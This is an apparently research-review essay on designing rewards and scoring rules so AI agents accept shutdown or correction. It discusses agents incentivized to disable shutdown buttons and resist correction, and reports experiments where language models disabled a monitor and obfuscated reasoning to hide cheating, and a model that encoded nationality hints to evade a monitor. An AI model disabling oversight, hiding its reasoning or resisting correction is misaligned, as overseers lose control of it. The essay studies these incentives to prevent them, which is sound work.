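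One of Chen and Kash's examples avoids the large payments by having the decision maker take each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success, which cancels the division in the score. But the forecasts then determine how likely each action is, so an overseer using this method couldn't make a press likely just because it distrusted the agent.

### Forecasters who care about the decision

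*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) addresses experts who have a stake in the decision that their forecasts inform. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor hires the hall.

Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the forecast is above 50 percent, the kickback is worth 10, and the forecaster's score is −100 times the squared error. A forecaster who believes rain is 40 percent likely expects to lose only about 1 by reporting just over 50 percent, and gains the kickback. Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule that pays an ordinary proper score minus what the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor deducts 10 every time she hires the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback and the forecaster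 does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that a compensation rule is proper only if it has this form.

One of these rules is close to a correction payment. It pays the expert the difference between what it would have gained from its preferred decision and what it gained from the actual one. The mayor can calculate this because she sees the weather regardless of where she holds the ceremony, but an overseer that has pressed the button doesn't see what u would have been otherwise. Boutilier points out that this model avoids difficulties that arise in Othman and Sandholm's problem, where the decision determines what anyone can observe.

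The mayor may know the forecaster's interests only roughly. Suppose she knows that the kickback is worth between 8 and 12, and deducts 8. If it is actually worth 10, the forecaster still gains 2 when she hires the hall, and so benefits from exaggerating if the true forecast is above about 36 percent. Without the deduction, the threshold would be about 18 percent.

Boutilier proves general limits of this kind. If the decision maker knows each of the expert's utilities to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the decision maker picks its estimate from the same point in every range, such as the bottom or the middle. Penalties for misreporting limit the size of the lie to √(4δ/m), where m measures how sharply the expected score curves. The decision maker's loss is also limited, because the expert gains from misreporting mainly when the forecast is close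 to the point where the decision changes, and a wrong choice there does the decision maker little harm. The scoring rule therefore needs to be strict only near such points.

An overseer that wrote u and v might know the agent's utilities well, even if it knew nothing about the agent's forecasts. But the deduction would remove the agent's reason to do its job along with its bias. Unlike a weather forecaster, who doesn't affect the weather, the agent is supposed to produce u, and if the overseer deducts all the u that the agent achieves, only the score is left.

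The limits are also weak when the agent's goal has gone wrong. In the earlier example of a sign error, the faulty agent valued the risky path at 54 and the overseer valued it at −50. The overseer would have to allow for an error of at least 104, and could then guarantee only that the agent can't gain more than 208 by lying.

Boutilier suggests that a decision maker could obtain fully honest forecasts by adding some randomness to its choices, though it would then sometimes choose badly. With a smooth scoring rule such as the quadratic one, some dishonesty would remain, because a small lie benefits the agent and is barely penalized. The button lottery left an overstatement of q / b for the same reason.

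### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far we have assumed that the reports don't affect u or v. In practice, an overseer that expects a project to do well may give it more money or staff, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calculates the best forecast under the quadratic rule when a forecast pulls the true probability towards itself. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and the forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way towards the stated probability. The forecast with the best expected score is about 77 percent, which raises the true chance to only 71 percent, even though an honest forecast of 70 percent would be exactly right. The forecaster exaggerates because an event with a more extreme probability is easier to predict. Audits reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it. If they add an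 expected penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and 70 percent, the best forecast is still 72.5 percent.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They show that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point if the influence of forecasts varies smoothly and in a sufficiently random way. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

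With only two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as the overseer likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule makes accuracy exponentially more important for some probabilities than for others, so it would be hard to use in training. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

There may also be several fixed points. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate. Under the quadratic rule, 10 and 90 percent have the same expected score, so a forecaster restricted to honest answers would be as willing to start a run as to prevent one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster without giving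 it credit for its influence on the outcome. Each update treats the outcomes of the last forecast as given and moves the forecast towards them. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, and the forecaster doesn't choose which one.

An overseer can avoid some of this by asking what will happen given each decision, as the correction payment already requires. Boeken and colleagues show that an accurate forecast then always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. They mention competition between forecasters as a way to score such forecasts, and propose two methods of their own. One rewards the forecaster with the decision maker's gain plus a small proper score. This gives the forecaster an incentive to favor the best decision, but the overseer must be able to measure its own gains.

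Their other method subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. It needs at least two independent outcomes for the same forecast. With exactly two, x₁ and x₂, the estimated error comes to:

(x₁ − r) × (x₂ − r)

The product's expected value is (m − r)², with no variance term. If a project yields 90 or 110 and the forecast is 100, the product is 100 when the two outcomes match and −100 when they differ, which averages zero. A forecast of 110 gives an average of 100. The overseer could therefore set b high without using a lottery or making shutdown attractive. This might suit an overseer that runs many copies of an agent on the same task and corrects them together, but not one supervising a single long project.

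The agent can also affect the outcome through its own work. Chen and Kash mention research by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on forecasters who can act after reporting, such as employees who predict a product's launch date and can delay it. If an agent has a quadratic score and there is no press, its total is u − b(u − r_u)², which stops rising once u is 1 / (2b) above the forecast. In the example with b at 0.5 and a forecast of 100.25, an agent that found it could produce 150 units of u would stop at 101.25.

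The same thing happens after a press. Without scoring, C is a constant by then, so the agent maximises v, but with scoring it aims for the amount of v it originally expected. If it expected 5 units from shutting down and finds a way to get 7, it won't use it, so the overseer gets a worse shutdown than the agent could have provided.

The version of the score without x² avoids this. The agent's total then rises steadily with u, and with v after a press, as long as its forecasts are positive. Used alone, it gave the agent a strong motive to resist correction, but dividing the scores by the lottery's odds removes that motive. With the deduction of q / (2b), the agent's expected total becomes:

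m_u + b × (m_u² + m_v²)

The agent is again indifferent to the odds of a press, but it no longer maximises only u. With b = 0.05 and expectations of 100 and 5, it values a small increase in v about 1/22 as much as the same increase in u. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately gave their agent a similar small stake in v.

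## Rewarding the agent by its own prediction of an uncorrected future

When the agent's compensation for being corrected depends on its own reports, it has a reason to distort them. The corrigibility transformation, which Hudson proposed in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, rewards the agent when it chooses an action and gives no compensation after the correction button is pressed. The reward is a prediction of how much u the action would lead to if the agent refused correction.

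### How the reward works

A press becomes a request that the agent can refuse at no cost. In the forum post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Every action a then comes in two versions. In one the agent accepts any request that arrives while it is acting, and in the other it refuses. Let Q(a) be the predicted total of u, with later amounts discounted, if the agent takes action a, refuses any request and goes on pursuing u. The reward is:

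R(a, refuse) = Q(a)

R(a, accept) = Q(a) + δ

The bonus δ can be any positive amount. The agent gives no weight to rewards it might receive later.

If the agent couldn't refuse, Q(a) would be higher for any action that made a press less likely, so the agent would want to disable the button. If it can refuse without penalty, it gains nothing by disabling the button. Rewarding the agent with Q(a) for accepting as well removes its reason to refuse, and adding δ makes accepting the better choice. The agent also gets δ when no request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It has to ignore later rewards because it receives a new one at every step, which would otherwise give it a reason to avoid shutting down.

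The scheme of Soares and colleagues also left the agent maximising its expectation of u without a button press. Hudson's scheme rewards the agent directly with a similar quantity, so nobody has to forecast v or the probability of a press.

Hudson's running example is a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables the tile. In Hudson's experiments the target was worth 32 units, discounted by 5 percent per step, and the tile sent a request 90 percent of the time. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route via the button takes 14.

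| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, with δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Route via the button, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Route via the button, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, an agent that couldn't refuse would take the detour, since 15.6 is better than 1.9. After the transformation, the best action is to take the direct route and accept.

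### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it were certain that requests sent through designated channels would not change its goal. The main theorem shows that the transformed version of a goal is corrigible if the original assigns value only to the outside world and the agent's actions, not to which goal the agent has.

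The theorem also covers performance, provided that an action's consequences don't depend on the agent's goal when it acts. The transformed agent can then act just as the original would have, except that it accepts requests, and it expects to achieve as much u as the original up to the first request. The condition fails if people treat agents differently based on their goals, though Hudson expects this to favour corrigible agents because people will be more willing to cooperate with them. A further result is that no other corrigible goal would achieve more u if the agent were certain to keep its goal.

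As Hudson notes, the scheme gives the agent an incentive to leave the signal alone only if the agent must give up something it values to disable it. The stray 0.01 in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* would therefore still lead the agent to bypass the button.

Refusing must also carry no penalty in practice. If people respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the agent does better when no request arrives, so it again has a reason to prevent requests. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* suggests predicting what would happen if the refusal succeeded. The post accepts that the agent keeps its motive to resist correction through channels that nobody has designated.

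The proof also assumes that the agent judges an action by what the action causes. A reader of the post objected that language models may reason in other ways, and that training shapes a whole policy rather than single decisions. An agent that treated its choice as determining what its later copies would do might give up reward now so that they could keep collecting reward. Hudson replied that training probably selects against such reasoning, and that developers could train against it directly, but worried that this wouldn't be robust.

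Hudson extends the scheme to agents that the first agent creates. The first agent can refuse requests on their behalf, and it loses reward for any action that creates an incorrigible agent. This version assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and nobody has such a list.

### Where a wrong prediction cancels and where it doesn't

Suppose the predictor disagrees with the agent. Let E(a) be the agent's expectation of u if it takes action a and refuses correction, and let F(a) be the predictor's. The agent's reward is F(a) + δ for accepting correction and F(a) for refusing. The difference is δ however wrong F is, so an error in F can't make the agent refuse.

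This is an advantage over a correction payment calculated from the overseer's model, which gave the agent with the sign error a strong motive to avoid the button. Under the transformation, the same agent gets δ more for accepting correction, whether the predictor assigns its plan a value of 54, as the agent does, or −50, as the overseer does.

Errors don't cancel when the agent chooses between different actions. Write d for the direct route and b for the route via the button. The agent goes to the button if F(b) is greater than F(d), which is the same as:

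(F(b) − E(b)) − (F(d) − E(d)) > E(d) − E(b)

The right-hand side is the value the agent loses by taking the detour, about 3.6 units in the example. If the predictor is accurate about the detour but undervalues the direct route by 4 units, the agent disables the tile so that it won't send a request, even though the agent would still accept any request it received.

Such an error could easily arise from doubt about whether refusing works. If the predictor assigns a refusal only a 70 percent chance of success, the direct route's predicted value is 19.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7), or 14.0, which is less than the detour's. The agent leaves the button alone only if the predictor gives refusals at least a 79 percent chance of success.

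When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes, so ordinary experience trains the prediction for both. But the predictor can learn that refusals work only from real refusals, and *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* concludes that the overseer must let the agent refuse some requests during training. Hudson conjectures that the rate of allowed refusals can fall towards zero. As it falls, the predictor gets less evidence about refused requests, the case that determines whether the agent disables the signal.

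The transformation also gives the predictor's errors more weight. When the agent received a compensating reward only if corrected, a mistake in the overseer's model mattered little if a press was unlikely. Here the prediction is the whole reward. An agent that knows refusals work will still take the detour, because its own expectation isn't part of its reward. Even when nobody intends to correct it, the agent will also choose the plans that the predictor overrates most, just as Bob went to the pier.

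### Whether the predictor expresses the agent's beliefs

These problems disappear if the predictor and the agent hold the same beliefs. Hudson suggests training an actor-critic neural network, in which one output (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts reward. Because both use the same information and processing, Hudson thinks it reasonable to interpret the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs.

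Sharing a network doesn't guarantee this, because the two outputs need different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, it only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but to predict its total reward, it also needs to know how many parts are left. In a set of video games, they found that a separate critic's representation held 35 percent more information about which level the agent was in than a shared representation did, while a separate actor's held 20 percent less. They argue that no shared representation will generally be best for both. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shared network may be good at predicting reward but poor at improving the agent's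 actions, or the reverse.

A critic can also contain knowledge that the actor doesn't use. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained an actor and a critic as small add-ons to the same language model and tested them on household tasks described in text. At each step the actor proposed four actions. The agent completed 56.9 percent of the tasks when it took the most common proposal, and 70.4 percent when it tried each proposal in a copy of the environment and took the one whose result the critic valued most.

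Part of this gain came from giving the critic results that the actor had to predict. But the critic still helped when the original language model, with no extra training, predicted those results, and the success rate was then 61.7 percent. If the critic's values were simply the actor's beliefs, and the actor acted on them, consulting the critic should have added little. The add-ons share less than Hudson's two outputs would, so this result counts more against the general claim than against his particular design.

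Agreement between critic and actor would not be enough if both were wrong about which action is better, and critics often get this wrong. In the same study, Gao and colleagues estimated the true chance of success for pairs of proposed actions, and the critic ranked only 57 percent of the pairs correctly. It did much better when the choice strongly affected success, correctly ranking 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none.

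Results from mathematical reasoning are worse. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a standard critic could tell if the chance of a correct answer had risen or fallen between two points in a model's reasoning. It was right 50.34 percent of the time early in training and 45.91 percent at the end, no better than chance. In one case, a false step cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic predicted a slight rise. *VinePPO* (2024) had already found that a critic choosing the best of five possible next steps did little better than chance for most of training.

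The gridworld detour is a choice of this kind, between two actions of fairly similar value. A critic's estimates of the agent's prospects can be roughly accurate and still rank the two actions in the wrong order.

One could test whether the critic and the agent share beliefs by comparing the critic's values with knowledge that can be found elsewhere in the network. If the agent, when asked, reliably predicts that refusals succeed, but the critic values the direct route as if refusals often fail, then the critic's predictions are not the agent's beliefs. Observing that the agent follows the critic wouldn't settle the question, because training rewards the actor for following the critic.

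### Two forecasters in competition

A critic that learns to predict accurately may also learn to steer the actor towards actions that are easy to predict. Othman and Sandholm found this problem with a single expert. Hudson addresses it by using two critics and rewarding each for being more accurate than the other.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the method for any decision maker who consults several forecasters. With two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the other's, so the resulting scores always sum to zero. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever action the decision maker takes, and neither gains by influencing the choice.

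In the earlier example of two actions with a 50 and a 25 percent chance of success, suppose both forecasters falsely give the better action a 20 percent chance. The decision maker takes the worse action and both forecasters score zero. But if the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action, either forecaster can get the better action chosen by reporting 50 percent for it, and expects to beat its rival by 0.09 under the quadratic rule. A forecaster that exaggerates by giving the worse action a 90 percent chance gets that action chosen, but expects to lose by 0.42.

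Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report, the decision maker takes the best action and has honest forecasts for it. The forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but only a weak reason to be honest about them. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they disagree, the competition becomes a bet between them. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects to win the square of the difference between its forecast and its rival's, so each expects to gain most if the decision maker takes the action they disagree about most.

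Suppose both forecasters give the first action a 60 percent chance of success. For the second, one believes 50 percent and the other 10. If both report honestly, the decision maker takes the first action and both score zero. If the more optimistic forecaster instead reports 61 percent for the second action, the decision maker takes that one. The optimistic forecaster expects to lose 0.01 for its false report and gain 0.16 from its rival's error. The rival expects to gain 0.26. Both therefore expect to score higher than if they had reported honestly, even though both believe the second action is less likely to succeed.

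Hudson leaves forecasters with different information as an open problem, but reports an encouraging experiment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Without competition, the forecaster learned to influence the decision. Its accuracy across all the actions fell after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When two forecasters competed, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving, even when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to give the competitors different forecasts.

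Two copies of one critic will give mostly the same estimates, so the side bet should be small. They will also have the same errors. If both undervalue the direct route by 4 units, their estimates of it match, but the agent still goes to the button.

### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

An honest forecast can still omit details that would change the decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the method so that the forecasters also choose which outcomes to distinguish. In the paper's example, a company decides whether to replace its old software. Exceeding the target is worth 10, meeting it 9, a minor failure 5 and a major failure 0. When the forecast distinguishes all four outcomes, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new 7.45. If the forecast only separates success from failure, and the company treats the outcomes within each group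 as equally likely, the old software's expected value is 7.4 and the new software's is 7.75. The simpler forecast omits the new software's 20 percent chance of a major failure.

One forecaster proposes a set of outcomes, and a second may divide them further. Both gain from keeping the set simple, but if the second forecaster's division changes the decision, it receives a bonus taken from the first forecaster's reward. The first therefore simplifies the set only as far as it can without hiding anything that would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward for a single forecaster can produce this behavior in general, because the decision maker can't tell a harmless simplification from a harmful one.

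They also tested the idea on computer code. Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a second model judge which of two programs was better. When simply asked for tests, Claude proposed nearly 14 on average. When the prompt described the competition, it proposed fewer, and the second model's judgements were more accurate than with the ordinary prompts. After training with the competitive reward, six of eight smaller models proposed fewer tests, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

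In the earlier example, the overseer's model had one category for two kinds of maintenance work. A second forecaster would gain by pointing out the difference if doing so changed the overseer's decision. The overseer would still have to understand the distinction, and the proofs again assume that both forecasters have the same beliefs. Hudson and colleagues hope to eventually build a critic that names the features of the environment behind its predictions, which would make it easier to find out why the critic and the overseer disagree.

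### Tests of the transformation

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. The first had two shutdown tiles, one designated and one not, each with its own button. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one alone and accept shutdown requests from it. Hudson trained 64 networks with each method.

With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 percent of the runs. The tile sent a request only 90 percent of the time, so they accepted nearly every request. No other method, including a reward of 128 units for shutting down, reached 10 percent. Agents that had no option to refuse pushed the designated tile's button in 62.5 percent of the runs, compared with 3 percent for the transformed agents.

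In the second gridworld, the agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Standard agents refused about 95 percent of these requests, while transformed agents accepted between 95 and 98 percent. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided supervised fruit and picked about a third less ripe fruit than standard agents. A large reward for accepting worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but agents given this reward accepted just 74 percent of requests where fruit was scarce. They often passed over ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit.

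The third experiment used language models and changed only their instructions. Hudson gave three models 64 coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. In one version, the models could also disable the monitor. In the transformed version, their goal was to act as though they would disable it, without doing so.

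| Model | Disabled the monitor: original goal | Disabled the monitor: transformed goal | Obfuscated reasoning: original goal | Obfuscated reasoning: transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| All three | 73.4% | 1.0% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated about as often under either goal, so the new goal didn't simply make them give up on the task. The fall in disabling is weak evidence for the theory, because the transformed prompt included an instruction not to disable the monitor, and Hudson didn't compare that prompt with a plain prohibition. The fall in obfuscation is more interesting, though nearly all of it came from one model. The new goal included no instruction against obfuscation, but a model that acts as though the monitor will be off has no reason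 to hide its reasoning.

None of these experiments tests disagreement. The language models followed a goal given in their prompt, and no critic set their reward. In the gridworlds, each actor learned alongside its own critic in a small world where accurate predictions are easy. To measure the effect of a wrong prediction, someone could make the critic undervalue the direct route by a known amount and count how often the agent pushes the button.

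### Rewarding the agent by the overseer's forecast

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also train an agent to ignore later rewards, but they use the overseer's forecast in place of the agent's. At each step, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The aim is to prevent reward hacking over several steps, where an agent uses early actions to set up a high score that its designers wouldn't want it to have.

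In one experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. With MONA, the model didn't learn this because its reward for the summary didn't depend on the later decision.

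The overseer's forecast didn't need to be very accurate. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the forecast in a gridworld where the agent could cheat by blocking a camera. Even with a lot of noise, they found a planning horizon at which the agent did its task without cheating, though noisier forecasts needed a longer horizon.

The source of the forecast did matter. When they based approval for the loan summaries on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model actually made, the hidden hints returned. They conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not its real consequences. Hudson's critic learns from real consequences, so the transformed agent will pursue the same hacks as the original and will differ only in being willing to stop when asked.

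With MONA, disagreement between the agent and the overseer doesn't create the earlier kind of gap, because the agent gets no reward for being corrected and loses nothing it values if the button is pressed later. It does what the overseer rates highly. An overseer who sees the agent heading for the shutdown button can give that action a low rating, whatever its effect on u. But if the overseer doesn't notice that an action disables the signal, approval won't discourage it, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is.

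The drawback is that the agent can't use knowledge the overseer lacks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* gives this loss of capability as the reason for using the AI's own estimates instead.

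## Why an indifferent agent accepts bad bets about its own correction

An agent whose own beliefs set its correction payment is indifferent to a press, but it ranks its actions by E[u | no press; a] even when it knows that a press is nearly certain. It therefore acts as if there will be no press, which nobody believes, including the agent, and anyone who bets against it using the real probabilities can expect to win its money.

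A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, describes an agent that wants paperclips and is offered a bet on its own shutdown. The agent gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does. The bet stays in a sealed container until long afterwards, so it can't affect anyone's decision to press. If the chance of a press is 20 percent, the bet loses about 200,000 paperclips on average, and the agent knows this. It accepts anyway, because it gains a paperclip if there is no press, and if there is one, the correction payment makes up its loss of utility, though the paperclips are still lost.

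Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem doesn't protect this agent from bad bets, because the agent would ignore the possibility of a press whatever it learned from the other side's willingness to bet.

The same habit distorts decisions that don't look like bets. Suppose a plan has a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw, which would reduce the payoff by 20 units whether or not anyone stops the agent. The overseer presses the button in 90 percent of the cases with a flaw and 5 percent of the cases without one. Only about 2.6 percent of the cases with no press have a flaw, and the agent acts on that figure. It could run an inspection that finds and fixes any flaw but reduces the payoff by 1 unit. The inspection would prevent an average loss of 4 units, but the agent values it at about half a unit and skips it. The agent has less reason to check its own work as the overseer gets better at catching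 flaws.

### A lottery ticket and a device that presses the button

An agent can also exploit its own indifference. Suppose it expects 100 units of u and can buy a lottery ticket for 1 unit, with a one in a million chance of winning 200. The ticket alone is a bad purchase. But the agent can also build a device that presses its shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The only worlds without a press are then the ones in which it has won:

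E[u | no press; ticket and device] = 100 − 1 + 200 = 299

The agent buys the ticket and builds the device, although it knows the ticket will almost certainly lose and a button press will follow. Soares and colleagues found that their agent acts as if it could magically influence the world. Researchers have nicknamed this an "infinite improbability drive".

The device changes the chance of a press and also determines which worlds contain one. Once the ticket has lost, carrying on would be worth 99 units, but the payment is calculated as if it were worth 299. If shutting down is worth 5 units of v, the agent loses 94 and receives 294. The gap between the two was zero when the agent chose its action, but it is +200 when the device presses the button.

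Armstrong's version, in which a wire carries the overseer's signal and very occasionally fails, avoids this particular trick. The correction happens only if the signal gets through, and the payment compares that case with a press whose signal fails:

C(a) = E[u | press, signal fails; a] − E[v | press, signal arrives; a]

The agent's expected total becomes:

E[U; a] = (1 − q) × E[u | no press; a] + q × E[u | press, signal fails; a]

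With the device in place, a press means the ticket has lost, and a failed signal doesn't change that. The ticket and device are worth about 99 units, so the agent leaves them alone. This holds only if the agent can't influence the wire. If it could make the wire fail only when the ticket wins, it would make a press certain and expect 299 units again.

Even if the agent can't tamper with the wire that carries the button's signal, it acts on the wrong probabilities. It ignores every world in which the signal arrives, so it treats a rare wire failure as the certain result of a press. Suppose the wire fails once in a thousand times and the agent has 100 units of assets. The agent offers a businessperson a deal in which it makes sure that somebody presses the button. If the signal arrives, the businessperson gets all the agent's assets, and if the wire fails, the businessperson pays the agent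 1,000 units. The agent values this deal at 1,100 units, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The businessperson expects to gain 98.9 units, which is also the figure implied by the agent's own beliefs. The deal also gives the agent a strong reason to bring about its own correction, which the indifference scheme was supposed to prevent.

### Rewards that have the same effect as disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general connection between rewards and beliefs. Let Z be an event whose probability the agent can't affect, which they call unriggable. Give the agent a constant reward c if Z happens and its usual reward R otherwise. Its expected reward is:

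P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z; a]

Only the last factor depends on what the agent does, so the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises R and is certain that Z won't happen. In their example, an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

"'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards" presents this "effective disbelief" as useful. In its example, a robot gives out wristbands and drinks at a concert venue, and a human checks only 1 percent of its decisions about wristbands. If the robot earns reward only for customers the human has checked, it behaves as though the human checks everyone, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

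The agent can usually rig a press, so a constant reward for a press would give it a reason to cause or prevent one. The correction payment removes that reason. This extends effective disbelief to an event that the agent can influence, so the agent also accepts the bad bets that effective disbelief leads to.

Holding the chance of a press constant wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the button is pressed, and the agent can choose which of two coins to use. It bets on the first coin landing heads, staking 10 units to win 1, then chooses that coin so that tails triggers the press. The chance of a press is one half whichever coin it picks, so the press is unriggable. The agent still counts the bet as a certain gain of 1 unit, although it loses 4.5 units on average.

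### Northland and Southland

One might hope for a cleverer scheme that keeps the indifference and drops the bad bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent with consistent preferences can always meet two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected u.
- Weak indifference: if one action has the higher expected u when the event happens and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

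An agent that violates weak indifference sometimes gives up u to change the chance of the event.

In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier will urge the local king to surrender, so whichever country he visits has only a 10 percent chance of winning. He also charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits.

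| Courier goes to | Bet on | u if Northland wins | u if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

At first, the courier is going to Northland with a bet on Northland. Betting on Southland instead leaves the odds of the war the same and raises expected u from 0.1 to 0.8, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer it. Sending the courier to Southland with that same bet saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. Sane betting then favours switching the bet to Northland, and weak indifference favours sending the courier there too. This returns the agent to its first option, even though it preferred each option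 to the one before. Someone could charge it a little for every switch and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad restates it, rules out such cycles by assuming that the agent's preferences are transitive.

The contradiction doesn't depend on these numbers, since the post shows how to build a similar problem for any u that scores at least two outcomes differently. It also shows that weakening the indifference condition doesn't help. Suppose the agent only has to be indifferent between two actions when they have the same expected u given the event and the same expected u without it. If action A has higher expected u than B in both cases, consider a third action with A's expected u in each case but B's probability of the event. A sane bettor prefers the third action to B, and the weaker condition makes the agent indifferent between the third action and A. The agent must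 therefore prefer A to B, so it still satisfies weak indifference.

A reader of the post restated the story in terms of a shutdown button. Northland winning means that nobody presses the button. Visiting Northland means acting in a way that looks dangerous, which makes a press likely, while visiting Southland means acting in a way that looks safe. Betting on Northland means taking on a long project, such as building factories, that is worthwhile only if the agent can continue. Betting on Southland means doing cautious work that the overseer can interrupt without loss.

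An indifference scheme ranks the four actions by their values if nobody presses the button. The top-ranked action is to look dangerous and start the long project, which is worth 1.0 in that case. But a press is 90 percent likely, so the project's expected value is 0.1, while cautious work with the same odds would be worth 0.8. An ordinary maximiser of u makes the opposite mistake by picking one of the actions worth 0.8 and paying the courier's fee to get more favourable odds.

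### Whether to require both conditions

Some readers of the post questioned sane betting, and one argued that an AI with a shutdown button shouldn't plan for outcomes that are good by its own standards after a press. On this view, the AI only needs to choose sensibly about worlds in which it stays on, and the Northland example then produces no cycle. The reply was that such an AI would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will shut it down. The reader is right that the agent shouldn't pursue u after a press. But the million dollars would still have been useful to the overseer, and probably for the corrected goal v, so the agent shouldn't treat it as worthless after a press.

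Another reader imagined an AI meant to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or release a virus that makes people cleverer and also makes them love the AI so much that nobody would ever shut it down. If the chance of a press is close to zero either way, the condition on sane bets requires the AI to release the virus, since that produces more u. This is a good reason not to trust u, but dropping the condition wouldn't stop the virus, because an agent that maximises E[u | no press] would release it too.

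Others objected to indifference because a press of the shutdown button can be evidence that things are going badly, and a corrigible agent should arguably want to shut down when its users want it to. But someone pointed out in reply that an agent that would rather keep running, and shuts down only because its users want it to, has an interest in changing what they want. It could do this by being helpful or by letting them overestimate how helpful it is. Indifference to the press would still be useful in such an agent, even though it isn't all one wants from it.

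One reader suggested tossing a coin to choose between the two actions worth 0.8, which would leave the war's overall odds even. This works for the exact tie in the example, but a slight difference between the two values would give the agent a reason to stop tossing the coin. It also doesn't remove the cycle, which is in the agent's preferences between pairs of actions.

The post recommends looking for designs that violate one of the conditions in clear and limited ways. Sane betting seems the better condition to give up, provided someone can limit what the agent stakes. The agent can lose whatever it stakes on a bad bet, but a motive to control the button could leave the overseer unable to correct anything.

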